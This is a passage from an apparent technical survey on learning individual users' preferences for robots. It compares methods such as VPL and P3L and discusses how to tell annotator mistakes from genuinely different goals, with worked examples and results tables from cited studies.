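The main argument for this view is that people who disagree about a task still agree about most of it. Ana and Ben both want the robot to grip the banana without crushing it or knocking other fruit to the floor. One network can learn all of that from both of them and use their separate answers only for the shelf. It doesn't have to average people's wishes or sort people into a few groups. *StARS* (2026) makes a similar case for social robots. It favours methods that use what users have in common to infer a person's pattern from a few answers, because many other ways of personalising a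 robot need long histories or constant feedback.

The simplest version gives each user an identity embedding, a short list of numbers that the reward model receives along with the behaviour. Training adjusts these numbers together with the network's weights, so users who give similar answers tend to end up with similar lists. But someone who buys a robot after training has no list. Two newer methods infer a description of the user from a few of their answers.

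### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. The encoder reads several comparisons from one person and produces a bell curve over a hidden code z, which has 8 to 32 numbers in the robot experiments. The reward model takes a code drawn from that curve as an extra input, so the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

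P(A ≻ B) = σ(R(A, z) − R(B, z))

Training maximises

average over users of [ log-probability of the user's answers given z − β · divergence ]

Because the average is over users, the program handles one person's answers at a time. The answers must be grouped by person, but they don't need to include names or personal details.

The log-probability is the usual cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. It rises as the reward model gets better at predicting this user's answers.

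The divergence measures how far the encoder's curve for this user is from a reference curve that all users share. If the reference is the standard bell curve, each number in the code contributes

½ · (m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

where m and s are the mean and spread of the encoder's curve. This is zero when m is 0 and s is 1. The setting β controls how much the divergence counts. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising each person's answers, and it keeps the codes in one region, so that a code drawn from the reference curve describes a plausible user.

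The policy also takes the code as an input. It is trained on codes drawn from the reference curve and learns to behave differently for different codes. After a new user answers a few comparisons, the encoder produces a code, and the robot can act on it without retraining. Someone whose goals change, like the driver who is sometimes in a hurry, could answer a few new comparisons and get a new code.

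#### Putting rewards on the same scale

Comparisons don't set a zero point for each user's rewards, and they measure large gaps between rewards poorly. Poddar and colleagues found that different codes produced rewards of very different sizes. The largest rewards can dominate training when all users share one policy, though the differences would matter little if each user had their own.

Their solution replaces the reward with the average chance that this user would prefer the outcome to others in the dataset:

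scaled reward(A, z) = average over B of P(A ≻ B)

Ana's scaled rewards for placing the banana on the top shelf, counter and bottom shelf are 0.93, 0.50 and 0.07. Ben's are 0.50, 0.19 and 0.81. If the model's learned rewards for Ana were ten times too large, her scaled rewards would change only to 1, 0.5 and 0.

In a maze test, policies trained on scaled rewards succeeded more often than those trained on unscaled rewards. Dividing each user's rewards by their average, a more obvious remedy, made the method fail badly.

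#### Simulated control tasks

The researchers tested the method with simulated users on four kinds of task. In a maze, users wanted a moving point to reach one of two places, or one of ten in a harder version. A robot arm put a box in one of two places on a table. A mobile robot put a bowl in one of five places in a home. It also tidied five kitchen objects, sorting them by function or by material, depending on the user.

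VPL succeeded more often than a single pooled reward or distributional preference learning on all four tasks. In the two-goal maze, the pooled reward averaged the two goals, so the robot went to a place neither group wanted. VPL did about as well there as a policy trained with the true goals.

In the largest test, 100 users each had their own ranking of the five places for the bowl. VPL again did much better than the alternatives. But the robot only had to choose the place with the highest reward, so the 100 users could want at most five different things from it.

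Choosing questions by information gain reduced the number each new user had to answer. The paper reports a reduction by half in one place and from eight questions to about two in another.

Experiments on language models suggest that VPL does little harm when it isn't needed. With answers from a single simulated user, it predicted 77.2% of preferences, and an ordinary reward model predicted 77.0%. In a mixed population, VPL kept its advantage even when a new user got a quarter of their answers wrong.

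### When the reward model ignores the code

The divergence is zero if every user gets the same curve. A reward model that does not use the code can therefore remove the penalty completely, but it is then an ordinary pooled model. Statisticians call this posterior collapse.

Suppose two equal groups want opposite shelves, and each person chooses their own shelf 98% of the time. Without a code, the average loss on a top-or-bottom question is 0.69. A code that revealed the person's group perfectly would reduce it to 0.10, a saving of about 0.6. A single-number code with a mean of 1 or −1 and a spread of 0.5 would save nearly as much, but it has a divergence of 0.82, which is multiplied by β and added to the loss. The code therefore increases the total loss when β is 1 but reduces it when β is 0.1.

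In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found such collapses in language-model experiments. They measured the share of the code's numbers that varied noticeably between users. Each simulated user judged chatbot answers by a single value, such as honesty, from a set of either two or four. The table gives results for the larger of two language models at one setting of β.

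| Users' values | Pooled accuracy | VPL accuracy | VPL code in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 62.6% | 62.7% | 91% |
| Four | 57.4% | 57.1% | 0% |

With four values, the code collapsed in all six combinations of model and β. The first row is almost as discouraging, because most of the code varied between users but hardly improved the predictions.

The penalty can't be the only cause, because with two values the code collapsed at the smallest β but stayed in use when β was ten times larger. Kim and Kim also blame noisy answers, which are hard to compress into a code, and reward models powerful enough to predict well from the text alone. Poddar and colleagues had set β to zero on similar data, and with four values their method correctly predicted 61.5% of preferences, compared with 53.5% for a pooled model.

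Kim and Kim propose giving each user an imaginary opposite, made by reversing all of that user's answers. In a working encoder, this reversal changes the sign of the code's mean but not its spread, whereas in a collapsed encoder it changes neither. They penalise the encoder when the two means do not point in opposite directions. They also allow more flexible curves than the bell curve, and give the code more weight when a user's answers give a clear signal. With four values, accuracy rose to about 62%, and training took about 2% longer. They did not test the remedy on robots.

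### P3L: rewards built from shared directions

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), which builds each person's reward from a few directions that everyone shares. The method has no hidden code that could collapse.

1. An encoder turns each trajectory into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. The encoder learns by hiding parts of trajectories. Two copies of one trajectory with different parts hidden should get similar embeddings, and two different trajectories should not.
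2. For each comparison, the program subtracts the rejected trajectory's embedding from the preferred one's.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. The program keeps a few of them, together with their reverses, since one person may like what another dislikes.
4. A new user answers some comparisons, and the program gives each direction a weight according to how well it predicts the answers.
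5. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the weighted sum.

The weight of direction wᵢ is proportional to

exp( average of log σ( wᵢ · (preferred − rejected) ) )

where the average runs over the user's answers, and the weights add up to 1. More answers make the weights more reliable but do not push them towards the extremes.

Suppose the embedding of a banana placement has two numbers. The first is height, with 1 for the top shelf, 0 for the counter and −1 for the bottom shelf. The second is 1 for either shelf and 0 for the counter. Ana and Ben each compare all three pairs of placements once, without mistakes.

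| Direction | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Lower | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| On a shelf | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Off the shelves | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Ana's rewards are then 0.30 for the top shelf, 0 for the counter and −0.30 for the bottom shelf. Ben's are 0.02, 0 and 0.32. Both rankings are correct, although the program used the same directions for both people.

The first three steps of P3L don't require anyone's identity. Anonymous comparisons often aren't enough to determine who in a crowd wanted what, but P3L doesn't infer this. It learns about a person only in the fourth step, where all the answers are known to come from the same new user. A second version of the method does use identities, and its encoder gives similar embeddings to trajectories that the same annotator preferred.

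#### Accuracy and policies

Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated driving, a robot arm with four possible targets, a humanoid with five objectives such as moving forward or saving energy, and a kitchen where a robot arm could do two, three or four tasks. Each simulated user cared about exactly one objective. The table shows how often each method predicted a new user's answers.

| Task | Single reward | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, with identities |
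|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 70% | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Reaching | 55% | 52% | 94% | 93% |
| Humanoid | 76% | 75% | 78% | 88% |
| Kitchen, 2 tasks | 50% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Kitchen, 3 tasks | 53% | 51% | 83% | 84% |
| Kitchen, 4 tasks | 55% | 52% | 72% | 78% |

P3L also usually produced better policies. In the reaching task, its average score was 32 with identities and 29 without, compared with 20 for the better of two VPL versions and 17 for a single reward. In the driving task, one VPL version scored highest at 8.4, compared with 7.7 for P3L with identities and 5.1 without. The researchers attribute VPL's result to how they trained its policy, because a policy trained differently on the same reward scored 4.4.

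VPL predicted poorly here despite doing well in its own tests. In the two-task kitchen, its accuracy for each user varied enormously between runs, but the average over the two users stayed close to 50%. It had apparently learned one user's task in some runs and the other's in the rest, just as a single reward would. In the humanoid test, the researchers had to limit VPL to one comparison at a time because its encoder produced invalid numbers when given more. They also call this posterior collapse, but it is a numerical failure, whereas Kim and Kim use the term for a working code that goes unused. The results show that VPL can be hard to train on longer tasks, but they are weaker evidence about how a well-trained version would perform.

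#### Cost

P3L learned its rewards far faster than VPL. On one graphics card, VPL took 132 seconds to learn the driving task, while P3L took 1 or 2 seconds. On the humanoid task, VPL took five hours, while P3L took 7 seconds with identities and 14 without.

These times don't include policy training. VPL is designed to train one policy that serves any user, while P3L runs reinforcement learning again for each person. In the reaching task, each policy took seven million steps of simulated training. A manufacturer that had to validate every P3L policy would face the same problem as with fully individual rewards.

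### Directions that match nobody's goal

In the kitchen, the anonymous version of P3L predicted people's answers well, but the robot using it did poorly at completing the task its user wanted. The table shows the completion rates.

| Kitchen | Single reward | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tasks | 27% | 36% | 33% | 83% |
| 3 tasks | 18% | 13% | 24% | 80% |
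| 4 tasks | 0% | 10% | 5% | 66% |

With three tasks, the anonymous version opened the microwave in 70% of the attempts where the user wanted it opened, but moved the kettle in only 3% of the attempts where the user wanted that, and never switched on the light. A reward can rank recorded attempts correctly and still guide a robot poorly in doing the task.

The directions themselves may be part of the problem. Reversing someone's answer flips the sign of a difference but leaves it on the same line. PCA finds the lines with the most spread around the average difference, so people's answers can affect the result only by moving that average. If opposite preferences balance, the average is close to zero regardless of who prefers what, and the directions mainly reflect how the recordings differ. A large difference that nobody cares about, such as which way the arm swings, could then take up a direction,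 while a small one that matters to somebody is left out and can't be recovered by any choice of weights.

The designer also has to decide how many directions to keep. Kalra and colleagues chose the number by testing several values, and list this as a limitation.

Shared directions can still suit people with new goals. The researchers trained P3L on users whose goals covered three of the four reaching targets, then tested it on someone who wanted the fourth. After 30 answers, the anonymous version predicted that person's preferences with 94% accuracy and the version with identities reached 100%, while VPL reached 42%. Keeping the reverse of each direction probably helped, since some targets lie on opposite sides.

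### What a new user has to do first

P3L's new users answered from 15 comparisons in the simplest kitchen to 250 for the humanoid. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate 250 would take 12 to 21 minutes. That may be acceptable for a robot someone will keep for years, but not for a visitor who only wants it to make a cup of tea. In the reaching task, though, P3L's accuracy stayed close to 90% with far fewer answers than the 60 it normally used.

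Scarce answers also make the shared model harder to learn. Kim and colleagues found that, with 50 or 100 labels per simulated user, both identity embeddings and a version of VPL served users worse than grouping them did.

One response is to track how little the robot knows about a person. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a language-model method that turns each of a user's answers into a bell curve over shared preference directions and multiplies the curves together. Two equally informative answers give a curve with half the variance that one answer gives. The method can therefore use any number of answers, and a person who has given only a few gets a wide curve instead of a falsely precise description.

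Other systems avoid comparisons. *TacStyle* (2026) separates the task, such as pushing a door, from the style, such as slowly or forcefully, and lets the user describe the style in words. *PARAssist* (2026) describes earlier robots that learned preferences by watching someone do their share of a joint task, such as making pizza, or from written examples of where things go. A robot could learn more from a sentence like "fruit goes on the top shelf" than from a dozen comparisons, although people may find it harder to describe how an arm should move.

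A user could also set the preference directly. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid policy with an input that sets the balance between following commands closely and yielding when something pushes back. People can change this balance while the robot is in use, without retraining it. According to the survey, a wrong preference then becomes a safety problem, because it affects how much force the robot applies. Inferring the wrong code for a frail person could injure them, a more serious mistake than putting a banana among the toys for Ana.

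### Two people in the same room

Even with accurate descriptions of both Ana and Ben, a robot with only one banana needs a way to decide what to do with it when they want different things. VPL and P3L can calculate what each of them wants, but neither includes a rule for making that decision. Poddar and colleagues say that their work "does not aim to reconcile the diversity" of preferences.

The reward model is a neural network, so averaging Ana's and Ben's hidden codes may produce a reward that suits neither of them. P3L's rewards, however, are weighted sums, so averaging the weights also averages the rewards. In the example, the top shelf gets 0.16, the bottom shelf 0.01 and the counter 0, so the robot uses the top shelf. But each person's weights add up to 1 by construction, so they are a poor guide to which of the two cares more.

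Averaging VPL's scaled rewards across the household ranks the outcomes by their Borda counts, just as pooling equal numbers of answers from everyone would. But because each person has a separate reward, the household can apply a different welfare rule if it dislikes that result.

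## Whether the data can tell a mistake from a different goal

If Ben keeps choosing the toy shelf while everyone else chooses the shelf with the meals, a designer who holds the first view would correct or discount his answers, while one who holds any of the other four would use them as evidence of what he wants. Either approach could be right, so it matters whether the data can show which. Repeated questions, patterns across many comparisons and written reasons can help, but each misses some kinds of mistake.

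### Asking the same question twice

Careless people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, while people with different goals contradict each other more. For one pair of clips, let p be a person's chance of choosing the first clip. Across a large crowd,

agreement with oneself − agreement with a stranger = 2 · variance of p

Suppose half of a crowd has Ana's tastes and chooses the top shelf over the bottom one 98% of the time, while the other half has Ben's tastes and chooses it 27% of the time. On average, people will match their own earlier answer 79% of the time and a stranger's answer 53% of the time. If everyone instead chose the top shelf 63% of the time, both figures would be 53%. The two crowds give the same pooled answers, but only in the first do people match their own answers more often than a stranger's.

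People sometimes contradict themselves when they judge robots. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), 42 people compared 105 pairs of recordings of a robot arm moving cans, then judged ten of the pairs again. With an ordinary interface, they gave the same answer 79% of the time. If mistakes are random and equally likely on every pair, people choose the option they don't prefer about 12% of the time, and two people with the same goal would also agree 79% of the time. Much lower agreement between people would suggest that they have different goals.

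Some changes of mind follow a pattern. de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, showed 31 people the same 25 pairs of robot paths in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a first-person video. Answers from any two interfaces matched only 67–69% of the time. When people's answers differed between virtual reality and a screen, they tended to choose the shorter, straighter path on the screen. The researchers did not test this tendency for statistical significance, but it suggests that pooling data from two interfaces could make it look as if people had two types of preference.

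People are no more consistent when they compare text. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases.

Dropping inconsistent people from the data can change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, which probably reflects no preference. But in a set of harm ratings, the more consistent people also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings may be an artefact, since someone who rates everything 100 can't be inconsistent.

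Repetition also can't reveal a mistake that a person makes every time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass any consistency check. In a kitchen, someone might always read "put away" as "out of sight".

### Patterns across many comparisons

People who make independent mistakes tend to be wrong in different ways, whereas people who share a second goal agree with each other. Cultural consensus theory uses such patterns to infer the answers to a test while grading the people who took it, as *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) explains. A common check compares the two largest eigenvalues of the matrix of agreement between people, each of which measures how much of the agreement one shared pattern explains. According to *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*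 (2017), a largest eigenvalue at least three times the second suggests a single set of right answers.

Suppose seven of ten annotators share a goal, and everyone who has a goal reports it correctly 80% of the time. The table shows how the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix depend on the other three annotators.

| The other three annotators | Largest | Second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the same goal | 4.24 | 0.64 | 6.6 |
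| Guess | 3.16 | 1.00 | 3.2 |
| Share a goal that reverses half the answers | 3.16 | 1.72 | 1.8 |
| Share a goal that reverses every answer | 4.24 | 0.64 | 6.6 |

The check detects a minority that disagrees with the majority on half the pairs but misses one that disagrees on all of them, because disagreeing on every pair only reverses the sign of the first pattern. Three people who had mixed up the buttons would produce the same figures as three who actually held the opposite preferences.

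The three-to-one rule is also unreliable. In the 2017 paper, four of the eight datasets fell below that ratio, including two of the three about state capitals, where each question has one right answer. Perhaps many people shared the same misconceptions.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a similar warning about a statistical model they built to separate the effects of hard items, individual habits, momentary slips and differences of interpretation. The model will find two groups if experts agree among themselves and novices do too, even if the novices are simply wrong. The researchers treat such groups as evidence, but not proof, of different interpretations.

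### Disagreement about one feature

Knowing what people disagree about helps tell a mistake from a different goal. Suppose two clips differ only in how fast a robot pours nuts onto a plate. The table shows how many people choose the faster clip as the difference in value between the two clips grows for each person.

| Size of reward gap | Everyone prefers faster | 30% prefer slower |
|---|---|---|
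| 1 | 73% | 59% |
| 2 | 88% | 65% |
| 4 | 98% | 69% |

Agreement approaches 100% if everyone has the same goal and levels off at 70% if 30% want the opposite. But the last column would look the same if everyone preferred the faster clip and accidentally reversed 30% of their answers. Comparing clips that differ in something other than speed can separate these explanations. If the robot drops the cup in one clip, people who differ only about speed would nearly all reject that clip, whereas accidental reversals would still limit agreement to 70%.

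A mistake can still affect only one feature if that feature is hard to see. The interface Lyu and colleagues designed marked collisions and other notable differences between the clips, and people using it repeated their answers 89% of the time. It also chose the order of the pairs and prompted people to rest, so the marking may not explain the whole improvement. A designer could test for this kind of mistake by showing the disputed pairs again with the feature marked. If people then agree, they had probably overlooked it.

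People can also misunderstand a situation even when they see everything in it. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed thought at first that the robot must never knock a can over, because it wouldn't be able to pick the can up again. After he saw it pick up a fallen can, he cared less about collisions. His earlier answers would have looked like a strong preference for a careful robot.

### Written reasons

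Suppose three people choose the toy shelf for the banana. One writes "there's more room", another writes "that's where the fruit is", and the third writes "I couldn't see the other clip properly". All three made the same choice, but only the first clearly has a different goal from Ana's.

People can also check their own reasons later. Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people judged all the answers and explanations without knowing who had written them. An annotator who rejects their own explanation has probably made a mistake, while one who still accepts it when others reject it probably interprets the sentences differently.

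On ambiguous items, the odds that an answer differed from the consensus were nine times higher, but the odds that the annotator later rejected it were about a third lower. This suggests that people often disagreed for reasons they stood by. However, the researchers used the same annotations to identify the ambiguous items, so the figures may be partly circular.

People's reasons for their answers can also show that the question was unclear. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia. People who give different years may agree on all the facts. When a robot's instruction is ambiguous in this way, clarifying it may work better than adding a second reward function.

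### The hopper experiment

Chhan and colleagues tested whether a program can find a minority of annotators from their answers alone. They used a simulated hopper whose goal could be either to move forward quickly or to jump high. Of 15 scripted annotators, 11 judged clips by forward speed and four by height.

The researchers trained the hopper on the average of the two rewards. They paused after 25,000 training steps and again after 100,000, each time recording 100 trajectories and drawing 100 pairs for every annotator to judge. They then calculated each annotator's spectral weight, which reflects how well that person's answers fit the crowd's main pattern of agreement.

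After 25,000 steps, the weights separated the two groups, with the dividing line near zero. Trajectories that scored well on speed tended to score slightly worse on height. After 100,000 steps, the hopper had learned both goals, so trajectories that scored well on one usually scored well on the other, and the weights no longer separated the groups.

The result was similar with 150 annotators, 110 of whom wanted speed and 40 of whom wanted height. This time a program sorted people by fitting bell curves to their weights. It found two groups after 25,000 steps but only one after 100,000. The researchers used the two groups found at 25,000 steps and combined each group's answers separately. The combined labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority.

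This shows that a program can find a minority among the annotators without being given anyone's goals, at least under favourable conditions. All the annotators were simulated, and each one judged every pair. The researchers didn't train a policy on the minority's labels.

### Choosing clips that reveal a disagreement

The annotators' goals were the same at both stages, and only the clips had changed. If the two rewards follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, they rank a random pair of clips the same way with probability

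½ + arcsin(r) / π

The groups would agree on 44% of pairs if the correlation were −0.2 and on 86% if it were 0.9. At 0.9, the remaining disagreements would be easy to mistake for slips.

Chhan and colleagues say the two groups later agreed because the hopper's behaviour satisfied both. That may be true, but agreement alone doesn't show it, because the groups would also agree about a set of bad clips if the slower ones were always the lower ones. The disagreement could return if the hopper moved to a room with a low ceiling, where it had to give up height for speed.

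A designer who wants to find different goals should therefore show clips that force a choice between them, such as a fast, low hop and a slow, high one. Clips from early in training are also worth keeping. De Heuvel and colleagues created variety by training four policies to behave differently, and then showed two routes between the same start and finish.

Research on chatbots supports this advice. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferred answers varied far more than the answers of 21 language models. On average, four answers sampled separately from one model included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. Training on the more varied answers also made it easier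 to learn preferences that the usual data had missed.

Clips chosen to provoke disagreement can't show how often people disagree in ordinary use. For that, some of the pairs should still be random.

### Choosing the number of types

Chhan and colleagues chose the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), as Nikolaidis and colleagues did. Fitting one bell curve takes two parameters, a mean and a spread. Fitting two curves takes five: a mean and a spread for each, and the share of people in the first. With 150 weights, the second curve must raise the log-probability by more than 7.5 to justify the three extra parameters.

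A second curve can pass this test without representing a second goal. In the ten-annotator example, the three guessers and the three people who differ on half the pairs would all have a weight of zero. The two groups differ in that the people with a goal agree with each other. The hopper crowds included no group of guessers, so the experiment doesn't test whether the program can distinguish the two groups.

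Careless annotators can also distort the result of the alternative method, which is to use the number of types that best predicts held-back answers. Suppose 80% of annotators choose the better clip 90% of the time and the other 20% guess. A model with one type predicts that annotators choose the better clip 82% of the time, for an average log-probability of −0.47 per new answer. With two types, and enough answers to tell which annotators belong to which type, the average rises to −0.40. The method therefore gives two types, even though all the annotators who paid attention want the same thing.

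A manufacturer could end up training a robot for people who were guessing. To prevent this, the manufacturer could check whether the extra type's rewards are all close to zero, and whether its members give the same answer more than half the time when asked a question again.

Some researchers set the number of groups by a rule of thumb. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group text annotators by how often they agree, and base the number of groups on the smallest number of people who labelled any one item. This improved predictions across 40 datasets. But three labels per item will typically lead to three groups, even if the annotators all share one point of view.

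### Whether reward models recognise divisive comparisons

If a reward model could identify the pairs that people disagree on, a designer would know where to ask for more answers. *Diverging Preferences* tested this on two sets of chatbot comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which at least three people had judged each pair. Their preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

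The researchers read a sample of these pairs to find out why. The most common cause was answer length, which played a part in 38% of the disagreements in one set and 44% in the other. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24%. This is reasonable evidence that much of the disagreement was about taste, but the researchers inferred the causes instead of asking the annotators.

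They then measured how well reward models could pick out strongly divisive pairs. The score is the chance that a model rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which people agreed, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 0.40–0.49 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Mean and variance, original training | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, also trained on ties and strength of preference | 0.62 | 0.58 |
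| Probabilities for five grades | – | 0.65 |

The models that output a single number did no better than guessing. Those that record a distribution did better, but even the best score is too low to rely on for individual pairs.

Single-number models should fail in the same way for robots, since robot reward models use the same formula. The alternatives may not work as well for robots, because they learned from thousands of pairs with several judgements each, while robot datasets often have a few hundred pairs with one judgement each. Mistakes may also be more common with robot clips, since a person can reread a chatbot's answer, but de Heuvel and colleagues' participants couldn't replay a clip.

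### What only people can explain

Suppose several people choose the toy shelf every time and agree with the majority about everything else. They may like that shelf, or they may all mistakenly believe the household keeps its fruit there. Both explanations predict the same answers to every comparison, so no amount of this data can show which is correct.

A designer could tell these people what is on each shelf and ask again. Anyone who changes their answer was probably mistaken. But someone may stick with the toy shelf because they think children eat more fruit when it is near their toys. That choice reflects both a goal and a belief about children, and the belief could be wrong. The designer would have to decide whether the robot should follow the person's choice or question the belief.

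## Whether results from simulated users hold for people

Most comparisons of these methods use scripted annotators. PREC's 30 users, for example, were programs with fixed weights on three features. A method can do well in such a test because it suits the way the researchers wrote the annotators, but do badly with people. In the large studies with real people, researchers usually told everyone what to look for, so the answers contain many mistakes but few differences in goals.

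### How researchers script an annotator

A script answers instantly, while a person takes several seconds. The script also has a known reward function, so researchers can measure exactly how well the trained robot satisfies it. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) set out a procedure that later studies have reused. The script scores both segments with the known reward and then follows four steps.

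1. If both segments score below a threshold, it skips the question, as a person might when neither clip shows anything useful.
2. If the two scores are close enough, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise, it picks a segment at random, with probabilities from a version of the Bradley–Terry model.
4. With probability ε, it reverses its answer by mistake.

The formula in the third step is

P(A ≻ B) = σ( β · (V(A) − V(B)) ), where V = Σₜ γ^(H−t) · rₜ

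Here rₜ is the reward at step t and H is the number of steps. The script always picks the better segment when β is very large and picks either one with equal probability when β is 0. A γ below 1 gives later steps more weight. With γ at 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry 65% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested these five departures from a perfect annotator (random, short-sighted, mistaken, skipped and tied answers) one at a time. *PEBBLE* and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method performed well with skipped and tied answers, which even improved results on a four-legged robot. Both methods often performed badly when the script gave random or mistaken answers.

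The recipe makes three assumptions that may not hold for people. First, it assumes that a user's goal never changes, but the man who saw a robot pick up a fallen can cared less about collisions afterwards. Second, it assumes that the reward depends only on the simulator's measurements, which the reward model usually receives too. A person may care about something missing from those measurements, such as which shelf holds the toys. Third, it assumes that mistakes are independent of each other, so collecting more answers averages them out.

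To simulate disagreement, researchers give simulated users different reward functions, and they decide how many preference types exist and how much the types differ. Each user in the P3L experiments cared about only one objective, which makes the users easy to tell apart. If one user cares only about speed and another only about height, and the two features are unrelated, they agree on half of all random pairs. If they weigh speed and height 60–40 and 40–60, they agree on 87%, and their differences are much easier to mistake for careless errors.

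### How often people make mistakes

Chhan and colleagues chose their scripts' error rates to resemble a human range of 12–37%. Brown, Goo and colleagues measured that range on Atari games, not robots, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). They showed online workers pairs of recordings from eight games, with a short description of each game's goal, and asked which performance was better. They collected six answers per pair, kept the most common one, and dropped pairs where the vote was tied or most people were unsure. The remaining labels matched the game's score 63–88% of the time. The paper's full results also include a racing game, Enduro, at 59%, so the errors reached 41%.

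These are the error rates of majority votes, not of individual people. If the six people made independent mistakes and nobody answered "not sure", majorities that are right 63% and 88% of the time would imply individuals who are right only about 55% and 67% of the time, respectively. Individuals may have done better than this if most of them misjudged the same recordings, but then asking more people would not have helped much. In either case, simulating people with scripts that make independent mistakes 12–37% of the time overstates how much pooling can achieve. Brown and colleagues regard their figures as a worst case, however, since some workers may have clicked at random to get paid.

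The error rate alone also doesn't show how much harm the mistakes do. On Beam Rider, where 37% of the labels were wrong, the trained program scored slightly higher than one trained on perfect rankings, but on Enduro it scored almost nothing.

### Scripts and people on the same tasks

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared human labellers with an error-free script. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk or run, using ten rounds of questions for each task. In every round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs, and the most common answer became the label. The 2,033 participants came from 46 countries, and all of them read a description of what success meant.

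The researchers gave a robot trained on the true reward a score of 1 and scored the other robots relative to it. In the first round, people and the script judged the same clips.

| Task | After first round: people | After first round: script | After last round: people | After last round: script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

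People's answers were more useful at the start, even though they matched the script's on only 58–75% of the pairs. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties, since people often called two clumsy attempts equally good, while the script always chose one. Scores then stayed close until the last round, after which the robots trained on the script's answers did better. They suggest that people struggle to guide a robot that is already close to the target behaviour. They conclude that scripts are good enough for developing and comparing methods, but that the final scores may not carry over to people.

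The comparison favours the script somewhat, because its own reward function also determined the scores. A robot would have lost points for standing in a way that people liked but the reward function scored low. After the first round, the people and the script also compared different clips, since each set of answers had trained a different robot.

The study also measured how much people agreed, which few robot studies do. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Everyone had the same instructions, so the low initial agreement was probably due to clips that were hard to judge rather than different goals. A designer who saw only the answers might well have concluded that people had several types of preferences.

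Removing the disputed pairs did not reliably help. After one round, a robot trained to walk using the 100 pairs with the most agreement scored 0.56, compared with 0.87 using 100 random pairs. The pattern was similar for standing, but the high-agreement pairs did slightly better for running.

### A large set of crowd labels

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) provides one of the main collections of human comparisons for robot-like tasks. About 100 paid workers with no background in robotics compared clips of walking robots, mazes, a robot hand, simulated driving and Atari games. Most of the 30 datasets contain 2,000 comparisons.

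The workers followed detailed rules, which told them to rate a walking robot that travels far on one leg below one that walks normally. If two cars on a straight road both arrived safely but their average speeds differed by more than three metres per second, workers had to choose the faster one, even if they would be nervous riding in it. They always had to prefer a door that was open wider, which settled how to judge partial completion. Workers also saw five examples that experts had labelled and explained, and the researchers discarded labels from work that fell below an accuracy threshold on expert-labelled questions. In a test on one driving task, these steps brought agreement with the experts to 98%.

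The table compares policies trained on three kinds of reward. Except for driving, where the figures are success rates, 100 is an expert's score.

| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Scripted answers | Crowd answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Mazes | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving | 70% | 63% | 71% |

Crowd answers did nearly as well as scripted ones here, and better in driving. But the result depends on the training method. With another reinforcement learning algorithm and the same kind of reward network, training on crowd answers gave a score of 52 on walking and running, compared with 75 for scripted answers. When the researchers replaced the reward network with a transformer, which can take a whole clip into account, crowd answers gave 72 and scripted answers 63.

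These results are good evidence that ordinary people can teach a robot a goal that someone else has defined. They provide little evidence about people with different goals, because the rules, examples and filters were meant to make the workers' judgements match the experts'.

#### Choosing questions for a crowd

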